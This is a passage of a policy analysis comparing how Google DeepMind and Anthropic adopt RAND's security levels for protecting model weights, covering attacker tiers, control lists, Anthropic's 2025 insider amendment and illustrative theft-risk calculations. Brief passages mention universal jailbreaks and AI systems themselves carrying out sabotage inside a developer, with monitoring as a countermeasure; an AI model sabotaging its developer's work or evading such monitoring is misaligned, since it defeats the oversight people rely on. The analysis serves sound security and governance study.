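A company also can't freely swap one control for another, because different attack vectors can offer independent routes to the weights. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. A company with strong software defences can still lose its weights if an attacker finds a forgotten, poorly guarded copy. Better monitoring might substitute for some other software control, but it won't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to copy the weights.

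Incentives also matter. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise of their systems. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a company's system for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Competition makes this worse, because a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals do not.

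Nevo uses the argument to call for a national security programme, not to make RAND's lists binding, but it also applies to the choice of controls. A developer that selects its own security measures, pays for them and decides whether they are sufficient always has an incentive to call them sufficient too early. A list written by someone else is an imperfect check on that incentive, but without it the developer has no outside standard to judge its measures against.

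### When a different set of controls is good enough

At the end of chapter 6, RAND accepts that the best arrangement for a particular organisation may differ from the benchmark. But it says the benchmark can help distinguish an organisation whose security "consistently falls short" of what experts expect at a given security level from one that achieves similar goals in a slightly different way. An organisation that consistently falls short may be unable to stop the attackers that the level is meant to protect against.

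On this view, the list is evidence about whether a company has reached the level. At SL3, for example, RAND calls for more than one person to authorise sensitive access to the weights. A company might instead keep the weights on hardware that doesn't let any employee read them. It would lack the listed control but would have addressed the same danger, a lone insider copying the weights, and possibly more effectively.

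Suppose another company has no insider threat programme, only one layer of defence where RAND lists two, no outside team testing what a dishonest employee could steal, and no substitutes for the missing measures. It could conceivably still be at SL3, because RAND defines the level by which attackers a company can likely stop. But outsiders would need very good evidence to believe it, and each further gap would make the claim less credible.

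RAND doesn't specify how many missing controls amount to a consistent shortfall or who should decide whether a substitute is good enough, and a company could exploit that vagueness. Even so, RAND's position gives a company a definite question to answer about each control it lacks: what else stops the attack that this control was meant to stop? Google DeepMind's framework does not commit the company to answering that question. The disclaimer Google quotes says the benchmarks should inform security teams' decisions, but Google does not say whether they inform its own.

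In its conclusion, RAND describes the attacker tiers and the benchmarks as working together. With both, an organisation can assess whether it roughly meets a level's threshold and work out what to do next. A company that keeps the tiers but drops the benchmarks has less to base that assessment on.

RAND does leave companies free to decide which level a model needs. It states that the levels do not in themselves imply what security outcomes are required. Chapter 6 bears on how Google could know that it has reached the level it chose, but it cannot settle whether Google was right to start from SL2 for a model that could assist a mass-casualty attack.

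### How the RAND authors have used the levels since

Later work by the RAND authors is consistent with this reading. In the SL5 essay, Nevo keeps the definitions of the levels separate from the benchmarks for achieving them, and judges Google's plans by the attackers they would stop. Nevo objects that, for a model that could help cause mass casualties, SL2 would protect against opportunistic professionals but not against crime syndicates or insiders. The essay discusses version 2.0 of Google's framework, which had already excluded the benchmarks, but Nevo does not criticise Google for excluding them.

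Nevo makes a more basic complaint about OpenAI, that it has not committed to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google's use of a RAND level at least gave Nevo a definite claim to criticize, which is a benefit of adopting the goals alone.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how government or industry could get developers to adopt stronger security. Henry Alexander Bradley co-wrote both this report and the 2024 one, and Nevo advised on the 2025 report. It describes the 2024 benchmarks as preliminary systems that "roughly achieve" the levels. Mitch, Malone and colleagues also expect uneven security across the industry, partly because developers differ in the controls they intend to use and have no shared standards.

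For their strictest option, a government-enforced regime, Mitch and colleagues propose that some requirements prescribe measures and others set outcomes, including protection against nation-state attackers. They leave the detailed controls for later because standards in the field are still developing. So they share Google's view that it is too early to fix a definitive list, but they treat writing one as necessary.

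The closest thing to an update from RAND is its July 2026 report on research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the 2024 position there almost unchanged, including the disclaimer, the description of the benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements, and the test of a consistent shortfall. They also provide some evidence that the 2024 lists were incomplete, since their own list for the second level includes general security practices that the earlier report did not spell out.

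RAND calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that its benchmarks estimate what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted, or was expected, to protect something against a given attacker. The organisation decides what to protect, against whom, and which measures to add first. This description supports Google's approach less than it might seem to, because Google makes the decision that RAND leaves to companies but also replaces RAND's estimate with its own.

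For the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who disagreed about the highest security levels. The experts generally accepted that strong measures were both necessary and expensive, and differed more over whether the benefits justified the costs. The group was small and was discussing know-how, which is harder to protect than weights. But if the same holds for weights, a company that finds the SL4 controls too expensive has a reason to aim for a lower level, not to claim SL4 with fewer controls.

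## What do other developers take from RAND, and what do they choose themselves?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its own security levels, listed the attackers they should stop, and has chosen its own controls throughout. It cited RAND's report as one of several sources of guidance. Google, by contrast, names RAND levels but says little about which attackers they should stop. Anthropic's 2026 policy does name a RAND level, SL4, but as a recommendation to the whole industry rather than a promise about its own models.

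### Anthropic's levels and RAND's

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard as a set of safeguards that a model needs once its capabilities pass a threshold. Each standard includes deployment safeguards against people who misuse the model through Anthropic's products and security safeguards against people who try to steal the weights.

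Anthropic introduced its ASL numbers in September 2023, eight months before RAND's final report, which uses similar-looking SL numbers. The goals at the second level happen to be close. ASL-2 security should "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", and RAND's SL2 should likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts. The controls differ more. For instance, Anthropic includes an insider risk programme at ASL-2, while RAND first lists one at SL3.

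Under version 2.2, a model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level attackers, but had not yet written down what ASL-4 would involve.

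Google's nearest equivalent to the first of those thresholds is CBRN uplift, for which it recommended SL2 in February 2025. The two thresholds cover roughly the same danger, but Google aimed to stop opportunistic professionals, while Anthropic aimed to stop organised crime.

### Who ASL-3 security should stop

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic has to show that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 lists which attackers this covers. Anthropic gives no RAND equivalents, so the last column of this table gives approximate matches based on RAND's tier definitions.

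| Attacker | In scope for ASL-3? | Closest RAND tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC2 |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes | Weaker than OC3's insider, who starts with significant access |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No, since version 2.2 | OC3 |
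| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop new attacks using zero-days | No | OC4 |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 |

This is much more informative than a level number alone. A reader can see that Anthropic claimed to withstand a criminal syndicate but not a foreign intelligence agency that had singled it out. The treatment of states also follows RAND's principle that a tier describes an operation, not an organisation. A state-backed group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is in scope, but it is out of scope once it builds an attack specifically to target Anthropic.

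Anthropic's list is less exact than RAND's tiers in that it gives no budgets, team sizes or durations. "Organized cybercrime groups" could mean five people with a few weeks or a syndicate with a million dollars and most of a year. RAND's definition of OC3 specifies the team size, budget and duration.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a model that helps beginners, but a capable thief could pass the weights on to those beginners. Anthropic's reasoning does not account for this possibility, and neither does Google's reasoning about CBRN risks.

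### What Anthropic requires and what it merely expects

In October 2024, five months after RAND published its lists of security measures, Anthropic moved away from its own list. Version 2.0 of its policy made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that the company could adapt its safeguards as its understanding of the risks improved.

What remained in version 2.2 was four criteria that Anthropic had to satisfy:

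- **Threat modelling:** work out how the attackers, the assets and the attack vectors relate to each other, and plan to revise the result.
- **Security frameworks:** follow industry standards on access, supply chains and monitoring, and extend them where needed.
- **Audits:** plan to have the design and operation of the security programme checked, including by independent testers who imitate attackers.
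- **Third-party environments:** document how the criteria are met when a partner, such as a cloud provider, hosts the model.

The criteria were binding but loosely defined. For access controls, for example, Anthropic expected to use physical security, encryption, access management and other measures. The only number is Anthropic's estimate that the standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work in security or related areas.

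Under the second criterion, Anthropic lists existing guidance it would align with "where appropriate", including RAND's report, advice from the US and allied governments, and several general security standards. A reader who saw "SL3" might assume that RAND's SL3 list also applied, but "ASL-3" would not suggest that. Because Anthropic did not cite any RAND level, it did not need a disclaimer like Google's.

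Anthropic published a separate, "non-binding" description of its controls in October 2024, on the page that tracks changes to its policy. It listed seventeen kinds of control planned for ASL-3, many of them already in place, including research tools that work without direct access to the weights, decoy files made to look like model weights, and regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices. The list is more specific than anything in Google's footnotes, and most of the items describe something an inspector could look for.

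### The controls Anthropic chose for ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the standard, but it could not rule that out and applied it as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company did. It grouped the possible attacks into six broad vectors, where RAND has 38, and added more than 100 controls to those it already had. It singled out four:

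- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.
- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- **Approved software only.** Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list, which stops simpler kinds of malware.
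- **Stricter review of code changes.** Changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature that shows who made them. Claude helps to review routine changes.

Many of these measures also appear in RAND's benchmarks, though not all at the same level.

| Measure | What Anthropic reported in 2025 | Where RAND first lists a comparable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | In place for access to the weights | SL3 |
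| Outside experts imitating attackers | Regular, through penetration tests and rewards for reported flaws | SL3, with an elite team |
| SLSA, for software supply chains | In use, with no level stated | SL4, at SLSA Level 3 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Preliminary | SL4, enforced in hardware |
| Weights on a completely isolated network | May eventually be necessary | SL5 |

It would be hard to assign a RAND security level to Anthropic's controls. The company had begun work on a measure that RAND reserves for SL4, but its policy did not require it to stop attackers above roughly OC3. Anthropic also did not say how many independent layers protect the weights, a number that RAND specifies from SL3 upwards.

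The limit on outgoing data also shows how little a control's name reveals. RAND's experts had disagreed about whether such limits work, and Anthropic called its own version experimental and preliminary. Anthropic said it had already benefited from setting the limits, because doing so forced it to find out how data leaves its systems. But it expected the main benefit, making it very difficult to take the weights out before anyone notices, to come "over time". A checklist would have listed the control as present in May 2025, although it could not yet provide that benefit.

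Anthropic acknowledged other gaps. It planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some controls had exceptions, but it did not say how many or which. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the range it had set. That share shows effort, but a company can employ many security staff and still leave attackers a way to reach the model weights.

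The section on existing guidance in Anthropic's 2025 report does not mention RAND. It lists the company's certifications and NIST standards such as the Secure Software Development Framework, which is also on RAND's SL2 list. The policy had called for Anthropic to align with RAND's report where appropriate, but the company did not explain publicly which parts it considered appropriate.

### The insider amendment of May 2025

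Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed which insiders ASL-3 had to stop. It revised the footnote to "internal employees" in the policy's list of attackers in scope and left the main text unchanged.

In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from 31 March, the footnote committed the company to controls that would mitigate "most insider risk". It excluded only highly sophisticated insiders who were working for a state. Version 2.2, in effect from 14 May, divided insiders into two groups:

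- A **basic** insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 covers this group.
- A **sophisticated** insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3 does not cover this group, whether or not a state is involved.

The word "sophisticated" is confusing here because the definition depends on access, not skill. A resentful engineer who works with the weights would be a sophisticated insider even with no knowledge of hacking, while an expert hacker in the sales department would be a basic one.

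Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave two reasons for it. For CBRN weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might get an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that relatively few employees would be able to steal the model. For models that automate research, it mainly worried that the AI system itself might carry out sabotage inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

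The first reason is fair about likelihood, since anyone can attempt a jailbreak and few people can attempt a theft. But the comparison should also account for how much harm each could do. A single theft followed by publication would permanently give everyone an unguarded model, whereas a developer can fix a jailbreak once it finds out.

The second reason conflicts with Google's view. Google recommends level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research because a thief could use one to develop more powerful models. For the same reason, a rival laboratory would presumably want a model that could replace entry-level researchers. Anthropic accepted the point for more capable models, since it required protection against states once a model could dramatically accelerate progress. But ASL-3 had to be adequate for every model between the two thresholds, including those just below the higher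 one.

Whether the revision was minor depends mostly on how many people it moved out of scope. Anthropic gave no figure and did not define "systems that process model weights". The excluded group may be small if the phrase means a few servers where the raw file is stored, but it could be a large share of the technical staff if the phrase includes any machine on which researchers train or modify a model.

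Critics outside the company saw the change as quietly weakening the requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it. The timing raises the question of whether the controls Anthropic had ready would have met the older wording. They may have, but Anthropic did not address this in its changelog, and outsiders can't tell from the published text.

### How a standard can change while the controls stay the same

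Anthropic's control criteria for ASL-3 are the same in versions 2.1 and 2.2, but the standard became easier to meet because version 2.2 has fewer attackers in scope. The company must show that its measures protect it against the attackers in scope, which it can do by improving the measures or by shortening the list of attackers.

Suppose testers act as an engineer who is allowed to request an hour's access to a server holding the weights. They make up a plausible reason, a colleague approves the request, and they copy the file. This would have been evidence that Anthropic did not meet ASL-3 under version 2.1, unless the engineer represented a highly sophisticated state agent, but it has no bearing on the standard under version 2.2.

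Two-party control, one of Anthropic's most prominent controls, governs employees who need access to the weights and grants them that access for a limited time. Those employees seem to fit the definition of sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard no longer required it to stop. The control is still useful against them and against outsiders who take over one of their accounts. But Anthropic could have weakened the control's protection against the employees themselves and still met ASL-3.

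The exclusion also makes it harder to be confident about the attackers who remain in scope. A criminal syndicate could bribe or blackmail someone with access instead of breaking in. RAND's experts rated bribery likely to succeed for attackers at OC3, and Anthropic's list of attack vectors includes coercing employees. It is unclear whether ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop such a theft if the syndicate is in scope but the person it bribes is not.

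A developer that borrows someone else's attacker tiers, even without the lists of controls, can't drop attackers from a level without saying so, which is an advantage. OC3, the RAND tier that SL3 aims to stop, explicitly includes an insider with significant access. Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 has covered the tier's criminal groups but only the weaker insiders, so it falls short of SL3's goal despite having the same number. Had Anthropic promised SL3, it would have had to announce a lower level or an exception to RAND's definition before dropping the other insiders.

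Anthropic deserves some credit for making the change easy to find. It recorded the revision in a changelog, explained it and published a marked-up copy. A company that had never specified which attackers it defends against could have made the same decision internally without amending any text, and critics would have had nothing to notice.

### Version 3: SL4 for the industry, ASL-3 for Anthropic

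Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 also provided for deleting a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them any other way. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

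Anthropic's argument for this separation drew partly on RAND's levels. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. It gave this as an example of a wider problem, that a company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for very capable models alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

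The quotation supports only part of that argument because it concerns only SL5. Version 2.2 required ASL-4 security for the most capable models, with protection against states in general. RAND's SL4 already covers most routine state operations, so the difficulty of SL5 is a weaker reason to give up a commitment at the level below it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out the two sets of measures side by side.

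| Capability | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to produce known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the likely attackers |
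| Fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious research projects on security; log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

A fourth threshold concerns AI systems that might carry out sabotage. Here Anthropic recommends measures such as monitoring and code review, but no RAND level.

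In the first row, Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft, which is close to the goal of RAND's SL2. This is lower than the standard Anthropic set for itself in 2025, which required it to be highly protected against organised crime. For models that help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic's advice to other companies is now close to Google's, though Anthropic's own plan goes further.

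The gap is reversed in the second and third rows, where Anthropic thinks the world would probably need SL4 to be safe from theft of these models but does not promise to reach it. For new chemical and biological weapons, it plans to maintain protections that it designed against non-state attackers. For automated research, it plans to explore "unprecedented levels of security", which is a more ambitious aim than SL4, but this work could end without achieving that security. Version 2.2 required ASL-4 security, and the only exception was a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor reached the same capabilities first.

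Anthropic treats even its recommendation of SL4 as flexible. The security needed would depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If every leading laboratory and its government joined such a regime, they would not have to protect their model weights from each other, and a lower level might be enough. RAND's definition of SL4 would stay the same, but fewer models would need that level.

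In the third row, which covers insiders again, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with maximum access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. It says the safeguards should restrain the chief executive too. This goes beyond what RAND's SL4 requires and is very different from the 2025 footnote, but it is only a recommendation and applies only at the highest capability threshold.

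Anthropic's changelog does not mention RAND in any entry from version 3.1 to 3.4, which suggests that these revisions left the RAND references unchanged. Three of the revisions did change the thresholds that trigger the standards citing RAND. Version 3.1 clarified and partly changed the definition of automated research, and version 3.3 changed the definition of help with new chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that models would not cross the automated research threshold through "dramatic acceleration" if overall AI progress held steady, even if progress would have been far slower without them. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace may not indicate that. But some models that greatly speed up research would therefore not require SL4. A developer can thus make a standard easier or harder to meet by changing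 the capability that triggers it, as well as by changing the attackers it covers or the controls it requires.

### Why Anthropic gave up lists for future models

In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic says it still uses ASLs to describe its present safeguards. For future capabilities, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to say what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. Google excluded RAND's benchmarks for a similar reason, which is that the measures needed for each level will change.

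Anthropic acknowledges more openly than Google that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation. RAND gave the same problem as a reason for writing its lists. Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It also hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

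The policy also describes Anthropic's current protection of its model weights rather loosely. It explains in detail how Anthropic will guard against misuse through its products, but sums up the protection of the weights as "a number of noteworthy security controls". It does not repeat the list of attackers from version 2.2. The specifics may change, although Anthropic promises to keep its measures at least as robust.

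The Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months partly make up for this. Each report describes the company's current safeguards, and Anthropic must then either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. A control can therefore become partly binding once it appears in a Risk Report, even though the policy never required it. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version.

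### Three ways of using RAND

Anthropic's two policies and Google's current framework represent three different ways of combining RAND's work with a company's own choices.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Google, version 3.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the attackers to stop? | Yes, with a list in and out of scope for ASL-3 | In general terms, mainly for the industry | In part, chiefly for Security Level 2+ |
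| Does it cite a RAND level? | No, only RAND's report | SL4, for the industry | SL2, SL3 and SL4 |
| Does it list controls? | Yes, in broad categories for ASL-3 and more detail for ASL-2 | A few, mostly by referring to existing protections | Yes, for levels 2+, 3 and 4 |
| Are the controls binding? | The criteria are, but the measures under ASL-3 are mostly expectations | Specific measures may change if protection stays as strong | No, they are examples |

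None of the three adopts a RAND benchmark. Anthropic's 2025 policy gives outsiders the clearest idea of which attackers the company meant to stop, but Anthropic could change that list, and did. Google relies on RAND's definition of the attackers, which Google cannot edit, but readers have to look it up and guess how Google judges whether it has met the goal. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a RAND level to show how much security Anthropic believes the world needs, which helps public debate but gives little information about the security Anthropic has.

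A company could also commit to no concrete security measures at all, which was Nevo's complaint about OpenAI.

Anthropic now has a practical reason to want these differences resolved. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it does. The promise applies "as far as we can tell", and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met. On security, it would have to compare its controls with those of companies that describe theirs in different terms or barely describe them.

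## How different can two companies be while claiming the same level?

Readers may use a shared level number to compare two companies' security. The number could indicate which attacker a company should stop, which controls it uses, or how confident anyone can be that those controls work.

Google's version of the RAND levels specifies only the attacker, so two companies could both claim SL3 in good faith even if one was more than twice as likely as the other to have its weights stolen.

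### What a level number leaves open

Even the attacker part of the definition is imprecise, because RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders without giving a probability for "likely". A company that expects to stop 60% of such operations could use the word, as could one that expects to stop 95%. RAND gives percentages for its scores on individual attack vectors, but it doesn't use them to set a minimum for any level.

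Companies that claim the same level may also mean different copies of the weights. RAND considered five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's own use, public access over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs. A company might carefully guard the copies that serve its customers but let researchers work with a copy on a less secure server. A thief needs only one copy, so that company would have a poor claim to SL3, but a reader who saw only the level couldn't tell.

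Companies can differ even more in their controls and in how confident they can be that those controls work. One company might hire outsiders, give them an employee's password and pay them to try to steal the weights. Another might reason on paper that its defences ought to hold. If both conclude that a syndicate would probably fail, both can claim SL3.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They found that a company can do well on one of these elements and poorly on another. They gave Google 75% for stating its security goals, because it cites RAND's levels and explains why each capability needs the level assigned to it, but 25% for proof that its measures meet those goals. They assessed an edition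 of Google's framework older than version 3.1.

The scores for security measures ran from 0% to 74%, the widest spread of any group of safeguards in the study. Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages on its infrastructure that name specific encryption standards. xAI and Naver scored zero, and none of the twelve companies proved that its measures were sufficient. Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored documents, not practice. A company that publishes nothing may still protect its weights well, so the spread is better evidence of differences in how companies describe their security than in how well they protect their weights.

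### Security Level 2+ beside RAND's lists

Security Level 2+, which Google added in April 2026, is a useful test case because Google names the attackers and gives examples of controls. The attackers are insiders and well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state, largely the same ones that RAND's SL3 should stop. But Google DeepMind promises a weaker result. It describes the extra measures as "designed to address risks from" these attackers, and measures can address a risk without being likely to stop the attacker.

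The table sets each of Google's examples beside the nearest items on RAND's lists.

| Google's example for 2+ | RAND's SL2 list | RAND's SL3 list |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated insider-risk teams | No insider programme | Insider threat programme based on US government guides |
| Background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access | None | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems |
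| Review of training data for tampering | None | None |
| Untrusted inputs processed only in sandboxes | None | No sandbox rule, but a separate component detects and blocks hostile inputs |
| Advanced tests that imitate well-resourced attackers | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation | Elite, well-funded outside team with the system's code and employee credentials |
| Active searches for intruders; staff ready to respond at any hour | Qualified staff on call at all hours | Frequent checks for signs of a breach; automated detection of unusual activity; decoys |

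Google's measures cover training data, which RAND left off its lists because tampering with it is less likely to be part of a theft. Google's insider-risk teams, background checks and advanced tests resemble SL3 measures, but RAND's versions are more demanding. For example, Google doesn't say that its testers come from outside the company.

Google includes round-the-clock response among the measures it may add to an SL2 baseline, although RAND already lists it at SL2. Google doesn't list the measures in its baseline, so a reader can't tell where the baseline ends and the additions begin.

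Several SL3 measures don't appear among Google's examples for 2+ at all.

| Measure on RAND's SL3 list | What RAND specifies | Nearest statement in Google's version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorisation | At least two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy of the weights | Measures to prevent "unilateral access" are examples for level 3 |
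| Restricted interfaces to the weights | Staff use interfaces that make copying hard, or work on an isolated network; at most 100, 50 or 20 people have access, depending on its kind | Hardened interfaces are a general example of security, with no level attached |
| Two independent security layers | Each should hold if the other fails completely, and testers attack each one separately | A "defense-in-depth approach", with no number of layers |
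| Few copies of the weights | A small number of centrally managed locations; employees can't simply make another copy | Measures to isolate the weights are examples for level 4 |
| A large enough security team | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | No figure |

The first three rows matter most. In its commentary on SL3, RAND singles out hardened interfaces, layered defence and reducing the number of people who can reach the weights as critical or foundational for dealing with insiders. These measures limit what a dishonest employee can do, whereas Google's examples for 2+ focus more on finding one, through vetting, a dedicated team and searches for suspicious activity.

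Finding that person is harder than it sounds. RAND points out that a spy can pose as someone else and tailor the story to the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks the company should be more open, for instance, might hear from a supposed transparency campaigner. The employee may have passed every background check and may not realise that the request is part of a theft. A rule against anyone copying the weights without a second person would still make the theft harder.

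Google may still have these controls, since its list for 2+ gives only examples. The evidence of a difference is strongest for multi-party authorisation, because Google adds measures against unilateral access at level 3, which suggests 2+ doesn't require them. Google doesn't specify a number of independent layers, but that is weak evidence either way. Still, a company could claim 2+ with all of RAND's SL3 measures, or with none of the first three in the table, without contradicting Google's text.

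### Nine routes to the same weights

An example shows how much this freedom can matter. Suppose a criminal syndicate tries one route from each of RAND's nine categories of attack vector. The routes are independent, and the syndicate gets the weights if any one of them succeeds.

Firm A has decent defences on every route, each with a 2% chance of failing. Firm B has excellent technical defences, with a 0.5% chance of failing on each of eight routes. But its engineers can copy the weights without anyone else's approval, so a syndicate that tries to bribe or blackmail one of them has a 40% chance of success.

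To keep its weights, a firm has to hold on all nine routes, so the chances of holding multiply:

- **Firm A:** 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.83, which leaves about a 17% chance of theft.
- **Firm B:** 0.995⁸ × 0.60 ≈ 0.58, which leaves about a 42% chance of theft.

Each firm is more likely than not to stop the syndicate, so each could sincerely say that it "can likely thwart" such an attack. But if two syndicates attacked separately, the chance of at least one theft would rise to about 30% for Firm A and 67% for Firm B. Firm B might still look safer, since it beats Firm A on eight of the nine routes.

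The next table shows what Firm B would gain from different improvements.

| Change at Firm B | Overall chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Halve the risk on the eight strong routes | 41% |
| Remove all risk on the eight strong routes | 40% |
| Cut the risk on the weak route to 2% | 6% |

Perfect technical security would gain Firm B about two percentage points, while fixing the bribery route would gain it about 36. This illustrates RAND's warning that more investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

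The comparison doesn't depend on the routes being independent. Real routes are not fully independent, since good monitoring would help against several at once and many thefts combine methods. However the routes are related, the overall chance of theft is at least the chance on the worst route and at most the sum of the chances on all nine. That puts Firm A between 2% and 18%, and Firm B between 40% and 44%.

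Firm B might not know about its problem. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed about digital attacks, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the category that includes bribery. Suppose Firm B's security team, mostly software specialists, puts the risk from bribery at 5% instead of 40%. It would then estimate an overall risk of about 9% and conclude that the company was safer than Firm A.

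In that case Firm B has planned for the right attacker but misjudged how the attacker would get in. Agreeing on the attacker doesn't correct this mistake. With a list of security measures that included multi-party authorisation, the team would at least have to explain why a single engineer could copy the weights.

### Matching other companies' security

Version 3.1 of Google's framework makes comparison between companies part of the safety decision. If the security of a model's weights falls short of the recommended level, Google DeepMind can still accept it on the grounds that existing measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities", or if Google DeepMind judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

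The tracked capability levels have no recommended security level, so Google relies on its own judgement that their protection is adequate. Google also says it may adjust a recommended level if publicly available models have much the same capabilities and weaker security, because stronger protection would then bring limited benefit.

The argument for this is reasonable when an equally capable model's weights are already on the internet, because guarding another company's version then does little to keep the capability from criminals. It is much weaker when the other model is merely easier to steal.

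Suppose Firms A and B have equally dangerous models and a syndicate attacks both, with each attack's outcome independent of the other. The chance that it steals at least one model is about 52%. If Firm A decides that it only has to match Firm B, and lets the risk on one of its routes rise from 2% to 32%, both firms would face a 42% risk and the chance of at least one theft would be 67%. Firm A's better security was therefore protecting the public even though Firm B's was weaker.

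The clause can only loosen the standard. A company that has reached the recommended level doesn't need it, so it matters only when security falls short of that level or no level has been recommended. The clause lets Google count other companies' weak protection as a reason to accept weak protection itself, though it doesn't require Google to do so.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks and raised the same concern about clauses that let a company judge its safeguards against what competitors do. They argue that such clauses tie the standard to industry practice instead of an absolute level of risk, which could let companies' standards weaken together. If two companies each justify their security by pointing to the other's, neither has to show that its own would stop any particular attacker.

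To apply its clause properly, Google would also need to know how well other companies guard their weights. Public documents are of little use for this. Anthropic, for example, grouped its controls differently and excluded employees with access to the weights from its ASL-3 standard. Companies may learn more in private, and Google DeepMind says it uses information from industry forums when it reviews its framework. But even a full description of Firm B's controls wouldn't include the 40%. Someone would have to estimate that figure, which Firm B's own team got wrong.

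Firm A can't show that its security matches Firm B's just by pointing out that both claim SL3.

### Would the same list make them equal?

A defender of Google's approach could reply that matching lists wouldn't guarantee equal security either, because two controls with the same name can differ greatly in quality. A second person's approval adds little security if colleagues approve every request within seconds. RAND warns that the approval system must not include a way to bypass it, such as an option to force a change through.

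Two companies could limit copying of the weights in different ways and still claim the same item on RAND's list. At SL3, RAND suggests letting researchers work with the weights through interfaces that the security team has approved, on a server that limits how much data comes out, or on an isolated network.

Even the limited server could take very different forms. In one of RAND's examples, the server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. In another, up to 50 researchers could each receive a gigabyte a month. If they all used their full quotas, the server would release 600 gigabytes a year, about 170 times as much.

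RAND also suggests an overall cap, such as 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model that would be 10 gigabytes a year, so the 50 researchers could not use their full quotas. RAND advises a wide safety margin because a compressed copy can perform well and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. Two companies that both "limit output" could therefore set very different limits, even if both had read the same guidance.

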